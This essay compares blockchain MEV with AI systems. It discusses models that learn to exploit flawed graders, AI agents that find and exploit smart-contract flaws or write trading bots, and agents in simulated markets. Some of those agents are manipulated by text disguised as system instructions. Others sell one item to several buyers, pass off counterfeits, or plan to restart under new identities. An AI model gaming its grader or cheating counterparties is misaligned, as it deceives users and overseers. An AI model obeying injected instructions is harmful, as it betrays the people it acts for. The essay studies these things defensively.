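AI developers can reasonably infer from MEV that a test nobody has yet exploited may still be easy to exploit. Sandwich attacks took more than three years to appear in the Solana data, and reinforcement learning can make a great many attempts in far less time, so it makes sense to search a grader for exploits before training a model on it. Jose and Stastny also trained models on a repaired version of their coding tasks, and those models didn't develop the broader bad behaviour.

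Lending protocols were safe only as long as attackers couldn't raise millions of dollars, and flash loans removed that barrier without any change to the protocols' code. A grader may similarly be safe only because current models can't find the answer file or work out how the scoring program runs. Developers need to test that assumption again with each new model.

Closing a loophole may not stop a model from trying to exploit it. If a protocol repairs its price feed, bots that can no longer profit will leave, but Gui's models kept looking for answers that weren't there. Repairing the grader helps most before a model has learned to cheat. After that, the developer may also have to retrain the model, and the experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that retraining can hide the problem instead of fixing it.

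Developers also shouldn't expect competition to limit the harm. Competition among MEV bots cuts their profits but usually not their victims' losses. In AI training, a successful cheat becomes more common without becoming less rewarding.

Højmark and colleagues expect models to follow their graders more closely as companies scale up reinforcement learning. If they are right, the comparison with MEV bots will become more accurate. Better grading would then improve how models behave wherever they expect a grader to check, but it would give developers little assurance about how the models behave elsewhere.

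## What changes when AI agents search for MEV or become its targets?

Models that find loopholes in their own tests can also look for them in smart contracts, and they can write trading bots. Looking for an opportunity is worthwhile only if

$$p \cdot V > c$$

where p is the chance of finding one, V is what it would be worth and c is the cost of looking. Suppose one contract in a thousand has a flaw that an outsider could profit from. If an engineer charges $500 to inspect a contract, the search pays only where a flaw would be worth more than $500,000. If a program does the job for $1, the threshold is $1,000. Large contracts were worth an expert's time at either price. Cheaper search matters most for small contracts, obscure ones, and new ones that nobody has got round to inspecting.

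### What a scan costs

In December 2025, Anthropic published a test of these economics using AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task unsupervised. Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave the agents 2,849 recent BNB Smart Chain contracts with no known flaws. The test ran on a copy of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk. An agent running GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 in total. The scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

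That is close to breaking even, before counting the researchers' time. If the agent had found only one of the two flaws, the scan would have lost money. At this success rate, a flaw had to be worth $1,738 to cover the cost of the search. The researchers had already excluded 20,651 contracts with published source code for having less than $1,000 available for trading. If the cost per contract fell to 12 cents, the threshold would drop to about $170, and many of those contracts would be worth scanning.

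A given level of AI ability has been getting cheaper to use. Across four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by 70 per cent.

Attackers also have reason to scan contracts soon after they appear. One of the two flaws would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June 2025, when more money was exposed, but about $2,500 in October. A real attacker took about $1,000 through the other flaw four days after the agents found it.

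A contract's developer faces the same calculation, with V as the loss to avoid, and can scan the code before anyone deposits money. But someone has to be maintaining the contract. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from one developer and found no way to contact the other. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money threatened by the first flaw.

### Better at attacking than repairing

The same project tested ten models on 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Between them, the models broke 207. Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that were exploited after that data ended. Three models broke 19 of them, for $4.6 million in simulated revenue. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of that revenue, so the reported growth rate, a doubling every 1.3 months, is a poor basis for forecasts.

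OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) tests agents separately on finding, repairing and exploiting 117 flaws, mostly from public auditing contests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on exploiting them, against 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. When asked for a full audit, they sometimes stopped after finding one flaw, which is enough for an attacker but not for a defender, who needs to find them all.

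*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the original study's conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". If so, an agent that gets better at finding flaws could quickly become more dangerous. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that the benchmark wrongly includes at least four flaws rated as severe that nobody could exploit in practice.

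A newer benchmark, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives lower scores. It used 541 real incidents on nine blockchains, and the best results were 37.5 per cent for detection, 43.7 per cent for exploitation and 23.4 per cent for repair. The tasks are different, so the lower scores don't show that agents got worse after February. The strongest agent, which used GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 cases at a cost of $2.39 each. Every case was known to contain a flaw, so that cost leaves out the main expense in the Anthropic scan, which was searching contracts where the agent found nothing. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

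There is less evidence from real attacks. According to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), the security company Halborn reported signs that an attacker used an AI assistant in the November 2025 theft of more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer. Balancer was large and well known, so AI can also help attack targets that were always worth a person's time.

*EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026) estimates that open-source crypto contracts hold more than $100 billion in assets. OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for defensive security work and says it monitors its models for misuse. That monitoring can't stop attackers who run their own models. Hiding the contracts' source code would make attacks harder, but users and auditors rely on reading it.

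### Bots that agents write

Finding a flaw can take an hour, but a bot competing for a place in a block may have only milliseconds, and a call to a large language model usually takes seconds. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses agents to write and repair bots in advance. The finished bots are ordinary software and don't call a model while they trade.

EVAGE divides the bot into three parts, which collect possible opportunities from blockchain data, plan the trades, and test the plan on a copy of the blockchain. A specialist agent handles each part, and a fourth agent sends errors back to whichever specialist can fix them. The process continues until the bot makes a profit on at least one historical case. The simulation must record that profit, so an agent's claim of success isn't enough.

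The researchers used GPT-5.4 and more than 1.5 million blocks from each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, covering February to August 2025. EVAGE first reproduced six strategies from published research, and human experts checked the code. EVAGE then produced five new variants. All five kept the original sequence of actions and added a better search for how much to trade, using a method already in the code, so they are new combinations more than new kinds of MEV.

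The table shows total revenue on Ethereum across three types of pool. In the liquidity strategies, a bot briefly adds its own money to a pool to earn fees from other people's trades.

| Strategy | Original revenue | Variant's revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich around several trades | 912 ETH | 14,560 ETH | 15.97 |
| Trade just after a large swap | 4,814 ETH | 39,650 ETH | 8.24 |
| Liquidity for several trades | 3,247 ETH | 24,797 ETH | 7.64 |
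| Sandwich that also adds liquidity | 906 ETH | 2,183 ETH | 2.41 |
| Liquidity for one trade | 49,986 ETH | 51,068 ETH | 1.02 |

The agents also adapted strategies to other types of pool and moved some to Base and BNB Smart Chain. Wen and colleagues put the model costs at under $60. Later adaptations were cheaper because the agents could reuse earlier code. This could shorten the period after a new blockchain or exchange launches when few bots are set up to trade on it.

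The revenue figures are much less reliable than the cost. In the replay, each bot had unlimited capital and no rivals, and paid nothing for its place in the block, although bidding for that place could take most of a real bot's profit. The largest profits from adding liquidity for one trade required an average of 4,259 ETH in capital. The researchers describe their totals as upper bounds.

The comparison between originals and variants has problems too. For the last strategy in the table, the variant had 27.0 million candidate trades in one type of pool, while the original had 4.7 million. Prices also affect the comparison. In one example, after somebody sold a large amount of ether for USDC, both versions immediately bought ether from the same pool. The original reportedly made 9.80 ETH. The variant spent eight times as much as the original did and reportedly made 71.32 ETH.

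But the evaluation valued USDC at a daily rate of about 2,876 per ether, while the reported pool data implies a price of about 2,596 just before the sale. The variant paid an average of 2,597 USDC per ether. At the pool price just before the sale, the variant would have roughly broken even, and the original would have made about 0.9 ETH. Most of the reported profit therefore comes from using the wrong price for that moment. A program that searches for the most profitable trade size will tend to magnify such an error, much as a model in training exploits a mistake in its grader.

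Better searching didn't always help, even by the study's own measure. In one type of pool, the variant that adds liquidity for several trades earned 496 ETH, compared with 761 ETH for the original, because the agents used a search method that didn't suit the profit curve. EVAGE shows that agents can cheaply produce working bots, but not that those bots would make money against experienced competitors.

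### Newcomers or incumbents?

Wen and colleagues expect tools like EVAGE to open MEV to smaller searchers. The opposing forecast is that easier coding will make little difference, because the advantage comes from speed, capital and access to private orders. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) provides evidence on both forecasts from 5.04 million arbitrages, liquidations and sandwich trades on Ethereum between September 2024 and October 2026.

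| Strategy | Active addresses, Oct–Dec 2024 | Active addresses, July–Sept 2026 | Trades by the 50 busiest, Oct–Dec 2024 | Trades by the 50 busiest, July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage between on-chain pools | 914 | 3,749 | 80% | 50% |
| Liquidation | 98 | 134 | 92% | 92% |
| Sandwich attacks | 207 | 133 | 99.5% | 98% |

Arbitrage and liquidation mostly use public information, while a sandwich bot has to see a pending order and secure the positions immediately before and after it. Wu argues that cheaper software therefore attracted newcomers to arbitrage and liquidation but not to sandwiching. The arbitrage figures fit this explanation best. The other figures fit less clearly because the number of liquidators rises and falls with the number of bad loans, and most of the fall in sandwich addresses had happened by early 2025, before the main rise in arbitrage.

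Wu emphasises that trading remained concentrated, with the 50 busiest addresses making about two-thirds of all trades over the whole period. But in arbitrage, over 90 per cent of the growth between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026 came from outside the top 50. The 50 busiest addresses went from about 181,000 trades to 191,000, while all other addresses went from about 44,000 to 189,000. Some addresses may belong to the same operators, and the counts don't show who made the profit.

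To find out whether AI played a part, Wu looked at outages at AI services. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of addresses releasing a new trading contract fell by about a third, with a margin of error from 8 to 51 per cent. It was down by a third again two days later. The same operators released other kinds of contract at close to their usual rate. Arbitrage by existing bots continued at 99 per cent of its normal level during the outages.

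This is fairly good evidence that some operators use AI to write their bots but don't need it to run them. EVAGE works the same way. Liquidations fit less neatly, because during outages there were only a quarter to a half as many as expected, depending on the comparison. They come in bursts when prices fall, so chance may explain the drop, but Wu leaves the question open.

The outages don't show that AI caused the rise in arbitrage addresses. New types of pool could have attracted some of the new addresses, and lower network fees could have made smaller trades worthwhile. Even if AI brought in newcomers, more bots competing for the same public opportunities should leave less profit for each. Most likely, both forecasts are partly right. More people can enter arbitrage, but the best returns stay with firms that have private orders or the capital and connections to trade against centralised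 exchanges.

### Agents whose next trade is predictable

An agent that trades can itself become a target. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, consider an agent that buys ether on one blockchain and moves it to another to sell. Let p be the purchase price, μ the price it expects on arrival and σ the standard deviation of that price. In their model, the best amount to spend is

$$x^* = \frac{p(\mu - p)}{\lambda \sigma^2}$$

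where λ is a setting that controls how strongly the agent avoids risk. With a price of 2,000 USDC, an expected price of 2,002, a standard deviation of 10 and λ set to 0.001, the agent spends 40,000 USDC. An attacker can estimate the prices from public data and work out λ from the agent's past trades. Hiding pending orders gives limited protection, because the attacker learns the pattern from completed ones.

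The attacker may also get advance notice, because a transfer between chains is visible on the first chain before the assets reach the second. These transfers take 242 seconds on average, according to research that Ye and colleagues cite. Traders who already hold assets on both chains finish their trades in about 9 seconds.

Ye and colleagues propose that agents randomly vary the timing, size and route of their trades. In their simulation, an attacker studied an agent's last 20 trades and guessed the timing and route of the next.

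| Level of randomisation | Attacker guesses both correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 29.3% |
| 0.8 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 7.6% |

They conclude that a level between 0.4 and 0.6 cuts exposure by more than half with only a modest loss of profit. But at 0.4, the attacker's accuracy falls by slightly less than half. A more sophisticated attacker might also do better, since this one used only simple averages and majority votes.

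The modest cost is plausible for changes in trade size. In the model, randomly varying the size with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the best size reduces the trade's risk-adjusted benefit before fees by only 1 per cent. Random delays could cost more, because another trader may take the opportunity first.

Ye and colleagues assume this predictability in their model. They collected 23,000 real trades from Ethereum, Arbitrum and Base, but used them to measure price differences between chains and didn't identify any of the traders as AI agents. The average gap was 0.044 per cent between Ethereum and Arbitrum, based on 28 minutes of overlapping data, and 0.013 per cent between Arbitrum and Base over five days. On a $10,000 trade, the second gap is worth $1.30 before costs of at least 70 cents, so a small loss to an attacker could wipe out the profit.

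The traps set for ordinary sandwich bots are better evidence that predictable software attracts attackers. An agent that consults a language model might behave less predictably than a bot with fixed rules, but Ye and colleagues didn't test such an agent.

Most AI agents' transactions so far probably aren't worth attacking this way. Ye and colleagues say that agents had made more than 140 million blockchain payments by early 2026, worth $43 million in total, though they give no source for the figures. That averages about 31 cents each. A simple payment also has no exchange rate for a sandwich bot to move, so the risk they describe applies mainly to agents that trade.

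## Could markets of AI agents be exploited through ordering and leaked information?

Most things people might send an agent to buy, such as a hotel room or a second-hand phone, don't trade through an AMM. The agent searches a list of sellers, asks some of them for offers, perhaps haggles, and pays. The order of events can still affect which offer the agent accepts.

Small markets of AI agents already exist. In December 2025, about seventy people at Anthropic let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, *Who Should Know What?*, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that, in a secret comparison run alongside the main market, people represented by the company's smallest model got worse deals than those represented by its best one, but didn't notice.

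### Who controls the order?

On Ethereum, builders and proposers decide the order of transactions. In a market of agents, the platform usually has that power, because it ranks the search results, relays the messages and determines when each offer arrives. It could favour one seller by delaying a rival's message by a second, and the agents couldn't easily distinguish that delay from a slow connection.

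Moving the market to a blockchain would solve only part of the problem. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's task into six stages, from finding a provider to settling disputes, with payment fifth. A blockchain's ordering rules may protect the payment, but by then the agent has already chosen a seller, often based on messages that never appeared on the ledger.

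### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers mostly at Microsoft, describes a simulated market built to study such choices. Every customer had an assistant agent and every business had a service agent. The agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

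They scored each purchase as

$$U = V \cdot F - P$$

where P is the price, V is what the order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The score has no penalty for waiting, so an assistant had good reason to compare offers before paying.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some smaller open models. All of them strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time in the reported conditions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of answering first as 10- to 30-fold, although GPT-4.1's ratio in that market is only 4.5.

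Position in a list mattered much less. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each one about equally often, so these models could evidently consider several options when they saw them together. Problems arose when offers arrived one at a time and an agent accepted one before seeing the rest.

Suppose three restaurants each make $4 on an order, and agents choose among them as GPT-4.1 did. Out of 100 customers, the first restaurant to answer gets 60 orders and earns $240, while the last gets about 13 and earns $53. Faster software could therefore earn the slowest restaurant up to $187 more. Cutting its price by $1 would lose it about $13 on the orders it already gets and win nothing from agents that have already bought elsewhere.

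When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the first-offer bias contributed, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

The race for stale quotes on a stock exchange would reward speed even if every trader were perfectly rational. In the simulated market, however, much of the reward for speed comes from the buyer's own agent, so a more patient agent could remove that part without changing the market's rules.

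### Do newer models still do this?

No one seems to have directly repeated the arrival test on models released in 2026. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), which draws on the same platform, restates the original finding. Other experiments on related behaviors have had mixed results.

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and repeated every choice with the options swapped. Five models picked the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, whatever its price or quality. Whoever controls the order of the list would control nearly all of these models' bookings. All five were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, although one still chose the first option about 81 per cent of the time. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose software tools. When two tools had identical descriptions,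 the first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, except that Claude favoured the second.

Training may help. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faced three buyers for an item listed at $34.99. The rules kept their opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained agent pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50 and ignored the others, one of whom could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning, the agent asked all three for the list price before choosing a buyer.

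So capable models can compare options they see together, but it is unclear whether the latest ones wait for a second offer. Developers could easily find out by rerunning the Microsoft test.

### What a leaked limit is worth

Agents also need private information to do their jobs. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay up to $100 for something the seller would sell for as little as $70. Any price in between leaves both sides better off. If the seller learns the buyer's limit, it can refuse anything below $99, and a buyer who might have paid $70 pays $29 more. The seller can do this without lying or breaking a rule.

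The limit works like the price tolerance in a sandwich attack, since the other side can learn from either one how much it can take. But an AMM can enforce a limit only if the order includes one, while a shopping agent doesn't have to reveal its limit to anyone.

A leak can also rescue a sale. Suppose the seller doesn't know the limit and thinks that any figure between $60 and $140 is equally likely. If it names one final price *p*, its expected gain is

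$$(p - 70)\cdot\frac{140 - p}{80}$$

This is highest at $105, so the buyer refuses and the $30 is lost. A seller that knows the buyer's limit asks for $100 and makes the sale, but the buyer gains nothing.

Erdogan and colleagues tested this trade-off with ten recent models, having copies of the same model bargain over a single item. With *coarse* information, the agents learned only whether a profitable deal existed. With *full* information, each learned the seller's cost *c* and the buyer's value *v*. The researchers scored the agreed price *p* by how evenly it divided the gain:

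$$W = \frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}$$

An equal split scores 1, and a failed negotiation scores 0. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange four messages, full information raised their agreement rate from 70 to 93 per cent but lowered the average score of their deals from 0.84 to 0.24. In the example above, a price of $91 scores 0.84 and a price of $98 scores 0.25.

The agent that spoke first often kept most of the gain. When there was time for only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information kept 97 per cent of the gain if they made the offer and less than 1 per cent if the buyer did. Longer talks made the split more even for several models. With six messages, full information improved the overall result for seven of the ten models, so it isn't always harmful. However, these tests revealed both sides' figures, whereas a leak usually exposes only one side's. When only one agent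 had exact information, it could still get the worse deal if it moved second.

Full information did more damage than coarse information in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Coarse information here meant the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost.

| Model | Share of possible gains achieved, coarse information | Share achieved, full information |
|---|---|---|
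| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With exact figures, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so offers often fell below asking prices. Nobody received the gains lost in these auctions, whereas a sandwich attack mainly moves money from the victim to the bot.

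### Leaks without a stated limit

A platform can see what an agent is searching for before the agent buys, much as a bot can read a pending order in the mempool. The platform could then tell a seller to raise the price. Sellers could also learn when to charge more from an agent that restocks an office every Monday, just as past trades can reveal a trading agent's next move on a blockchain. Both risks are inferred from MEV rather than drawn from studies of shopping markets.

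There is better evidence that a buyer's choice of model reveals something about how much its agent will pay. Kireyev estimated how much extra each model would pay for a hotel rated one point higher on a ten-point review scale, when rooms cost about $250. The estimate was $107 for GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version. The dollar amounts depend on how the prompt presents the choice, but the ranking of the models was stable. A seller that recognises the model can run its own copy and test prices to find the highest one it accepts. If many customers use that model, the result applies to all of them.

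### Agents that exploit other agents

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents opportunities to cheat in simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each. After 30 simulated days, the model under test took over 20 of the agents, and the simulation continued for a week. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and they did so more often when given sales targets and deadlines.

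The researchers also told agents to exploit other traders. In 33 per cent of the tested sellers' agreed sales, up from 15 per cent, both sides confirmed the sale even though the item was missing or in worse condition than advertised. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from goods the sellers had never had. The platform recorded these sales as complete.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents acting as sellers could pass off a poor product as a good one, and only buyers' ratings discouraged them. The researchers didn't tell the sellers to cheat, and asked about their plans before they acted. All the sellers planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 63 per cent showed an intention to start again under a new identity.

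In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they forfeited if a buyer successfully challenged it. Selling a poor product as a good one earned $6, while selling a good one honestly earned $4. The deposit was $8, so if buyers challenge a fraction *q* of the false claims, cheating with a deposit pays only when

$$6 - 8q > 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \frac{1}{4}$$

Average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both buyers and sellers did better overall. The deposits did little to reduce cheating when sellers were told they were in a price war. Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times, with one model that is now old, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

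### Generative extractable value

Sun and colleagues propose a broader measure than MEV for agent markets. Their *generative extractable value* (GEV) covers control over what other agents read as well as control over ordering:

$$\text{GEV} = \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{ctx}}} V(\sigma) - \sup_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\varnothing}} V(\sigma)$$

V(σ) is the value a party can expect from strategy σ, before subtracting the cost of gaining any control, and "sup" means the most it could get. Σ_∅ contains the honest strategies, in which the party does its ordinary job and sends only relevant facts. Σ_ctx contains every strategy open to a party that controls ordering, messages and context. The invented figures below show how the measure builds up.

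| What the party controls | Most it can expect | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its ordinary role | $10 | |
| The order of transactions | $14 | $4 |
| Also the messages that other agents read | $22 | $8 |
| Also the context those agents receive | $25 | $3 |

GEV in this example is $15, of which $4 corresponds to ordinary MEV. Another $8 might come from a sales pitch that persuades an agent to pay more although the facts haven't changed, and the last $3 from choosing which reviews or documents another agent retrieves before it decides. These amounts depend on the order of the rows. Ordering comes first, so a profit that either ordering or messages could secure is counted under ordering.

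Sun and colleagues derive a lower limit for GEV from a model of a sealed auction, rather than measuring it in a real or simulated market. In the model, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. They assume that messages can move each agent's bid up or down by at most δ. For example, if the bidders value an item at $100, $90 and $80, and δ is $5, a seller whose message raises every bid by $5 keeps the same winner but collects $95 instead of $90. GEV is therefore at least δ, even though the auction has followed its rules. If the second bidder had valued the item at $98, the winner would have paid $103 for something it valued at $100.

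There is some evidence that messages can influence real agents in this way. *Advertising to Agents* found that stacked praise with no checkable claims raised a tool's share of selections by about 43 percentage points in both models it tested. A warning in the agent's instructions helped only one of five models. In the Microsoft market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation, while whoever disguised text as system instructions often received all of GPT-4o's payments.

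Sun and colleagues prove that messages can't change an agent's bid if the agent calculates the bid by a fixed rule, using a value it settled beforehand and a standard description of the facts. Someone would still have to decide which facts to include in that description.

### Which repairs might work?

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation with formal rules for matching agents to one another, and favoured the rules. It also warns that some rules may have been too complicated for the models to follow, which gives market designers a reason to prefer simple rules.

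A platform could collect offers for a fixed window, say ten seconds, and then show them to the buyer's agent together. Replying faster within the window would give a seller no advantage, as in the frequent batch auctions proposed for stock exchanges. The Microsoft results are encouraging but indirect, because they compare a list of businesses with offers that arrive separately and don't test a window. But every buyer would have to wait, and a seller that could see the other offers might hold back until the last moment and undercut them by a cent. An agent could also create a similar delay itself by waiting for three offers before buying.

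Sealed offers would prevent that last-minute undercutting. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* that agents can at least take part in such a market. They had 11 models make sealed offers to simulated customers against three rival programs. Even the best model earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight. They didn't compare sealed offers with open ones, so their results don't show whether buyers benefit from the secrecy.

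Sealed bids for MEV passed much of the searchers' profit to whoever sold the position. Sealed offers to a buyer should likewise push prices down if the sellers don't collude, but the buyer can no longer use one seller's offer to bargain with another. Sealing offers also can't make up for leaked price limits. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions with simultaneous bids, and many trades still failed once the agents knew one another's values.

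A *random display order* stops the platform from favouring a seller by position. *Advertising to Agents* recommends it for lists of software tools. A random order treats sellers more fairly on average, but a model that always picks the first hotel would book a random one. A full shuffle would also discard useful rankings when there are hundreds of sellers. A buyer may do better to ask the model twice, reversing the order of the options the second time, and to look more closely if the answer changes.

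Researchers have tested *hidden limits* more directly than any other repair here. Coarse information improved auction results for most of the models Erdogan and colleagues tested, but secrecy can hide good trades as well as weaknesses. When two agents traded ten kinds of goods, knowing each other's exact preferences improved the results for nine of the ten models. A mediator that saw everything and proposed a deal achieved nearly all the possible gains, but both sides would have to trust it, as builders trust a relay.

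Agents can also give away their limits as they bargain. The trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* inferred buyers' budgets from their reactions to the list price. In the theoretical benchmark used in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer that moves first reveals its private information through its offer. A payment system could enforce a spending cap without showing it to the agent, but then the agent would have a harder time knowing when to walk away.

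*Verified identities* would make it harder for a cheat to return under a new name or fill a list with copies of the same shop. Limiting each user to one identity is also one of the restrictions that make an honest AMM possible when the block producer controls the order. But Sun and colleagues note that linking an identity to a cryptographic key doesn't stop somebody from registering many keys. Enforcing the limit requires checking who people are, which reduces their privacy and excludes some of them. Identity checks also don't stop a verified seller from cheating just before it leaves, which the deposits discouraged. Lei and colleagues tested deposits with agents, but not identity checks.

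*Audit logs* can expose conduct that no single customer sees. Wang, Shi and colleagues caught sellers promising one item to several buyers because their simulator recorded every action and every item's owner. Without the ownership records, the log would have shown only a series of completed sales. Sun and colleagues examined 219 feedback documents from a public registry of agents on Ethereum. In the fields they searched, no document had an identifier linking it to a particular task. Detailed logs also contain addresses and spending limits, so they can become a source of leaks. Even a good log helps only after the event, and only if somebody outside the platform may read it.

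The last option is *paid priority*, the approach that Ethereum and Arbitrum took to MEV. A platform could auction the right to make the first offer, so sellers would pay for priority instead of racing to run faster servers. In the restaurant example, sellers might bid up to $187 per hundred customers to move from last place to first. The platform would collect that money, and buyers would still get whichever offer came first. It would also earn more from agents that don't compare offers, so it would have less reason to correct their bias toward the first offer. This prediction comes from MEV and hasn't been tested with AI sellers.

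*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies a more promising kind of auction, in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's request. The winner pays its bid and then earns a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. In simulations, the losses from choosing the wrong agent were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. Because the reward depends on quality, an agent that expects to answer badly can't afford to bid high. Paying to make the first offer doesn't test quality in this way, so a restaurant may bid high only because it overcharges for lunch.
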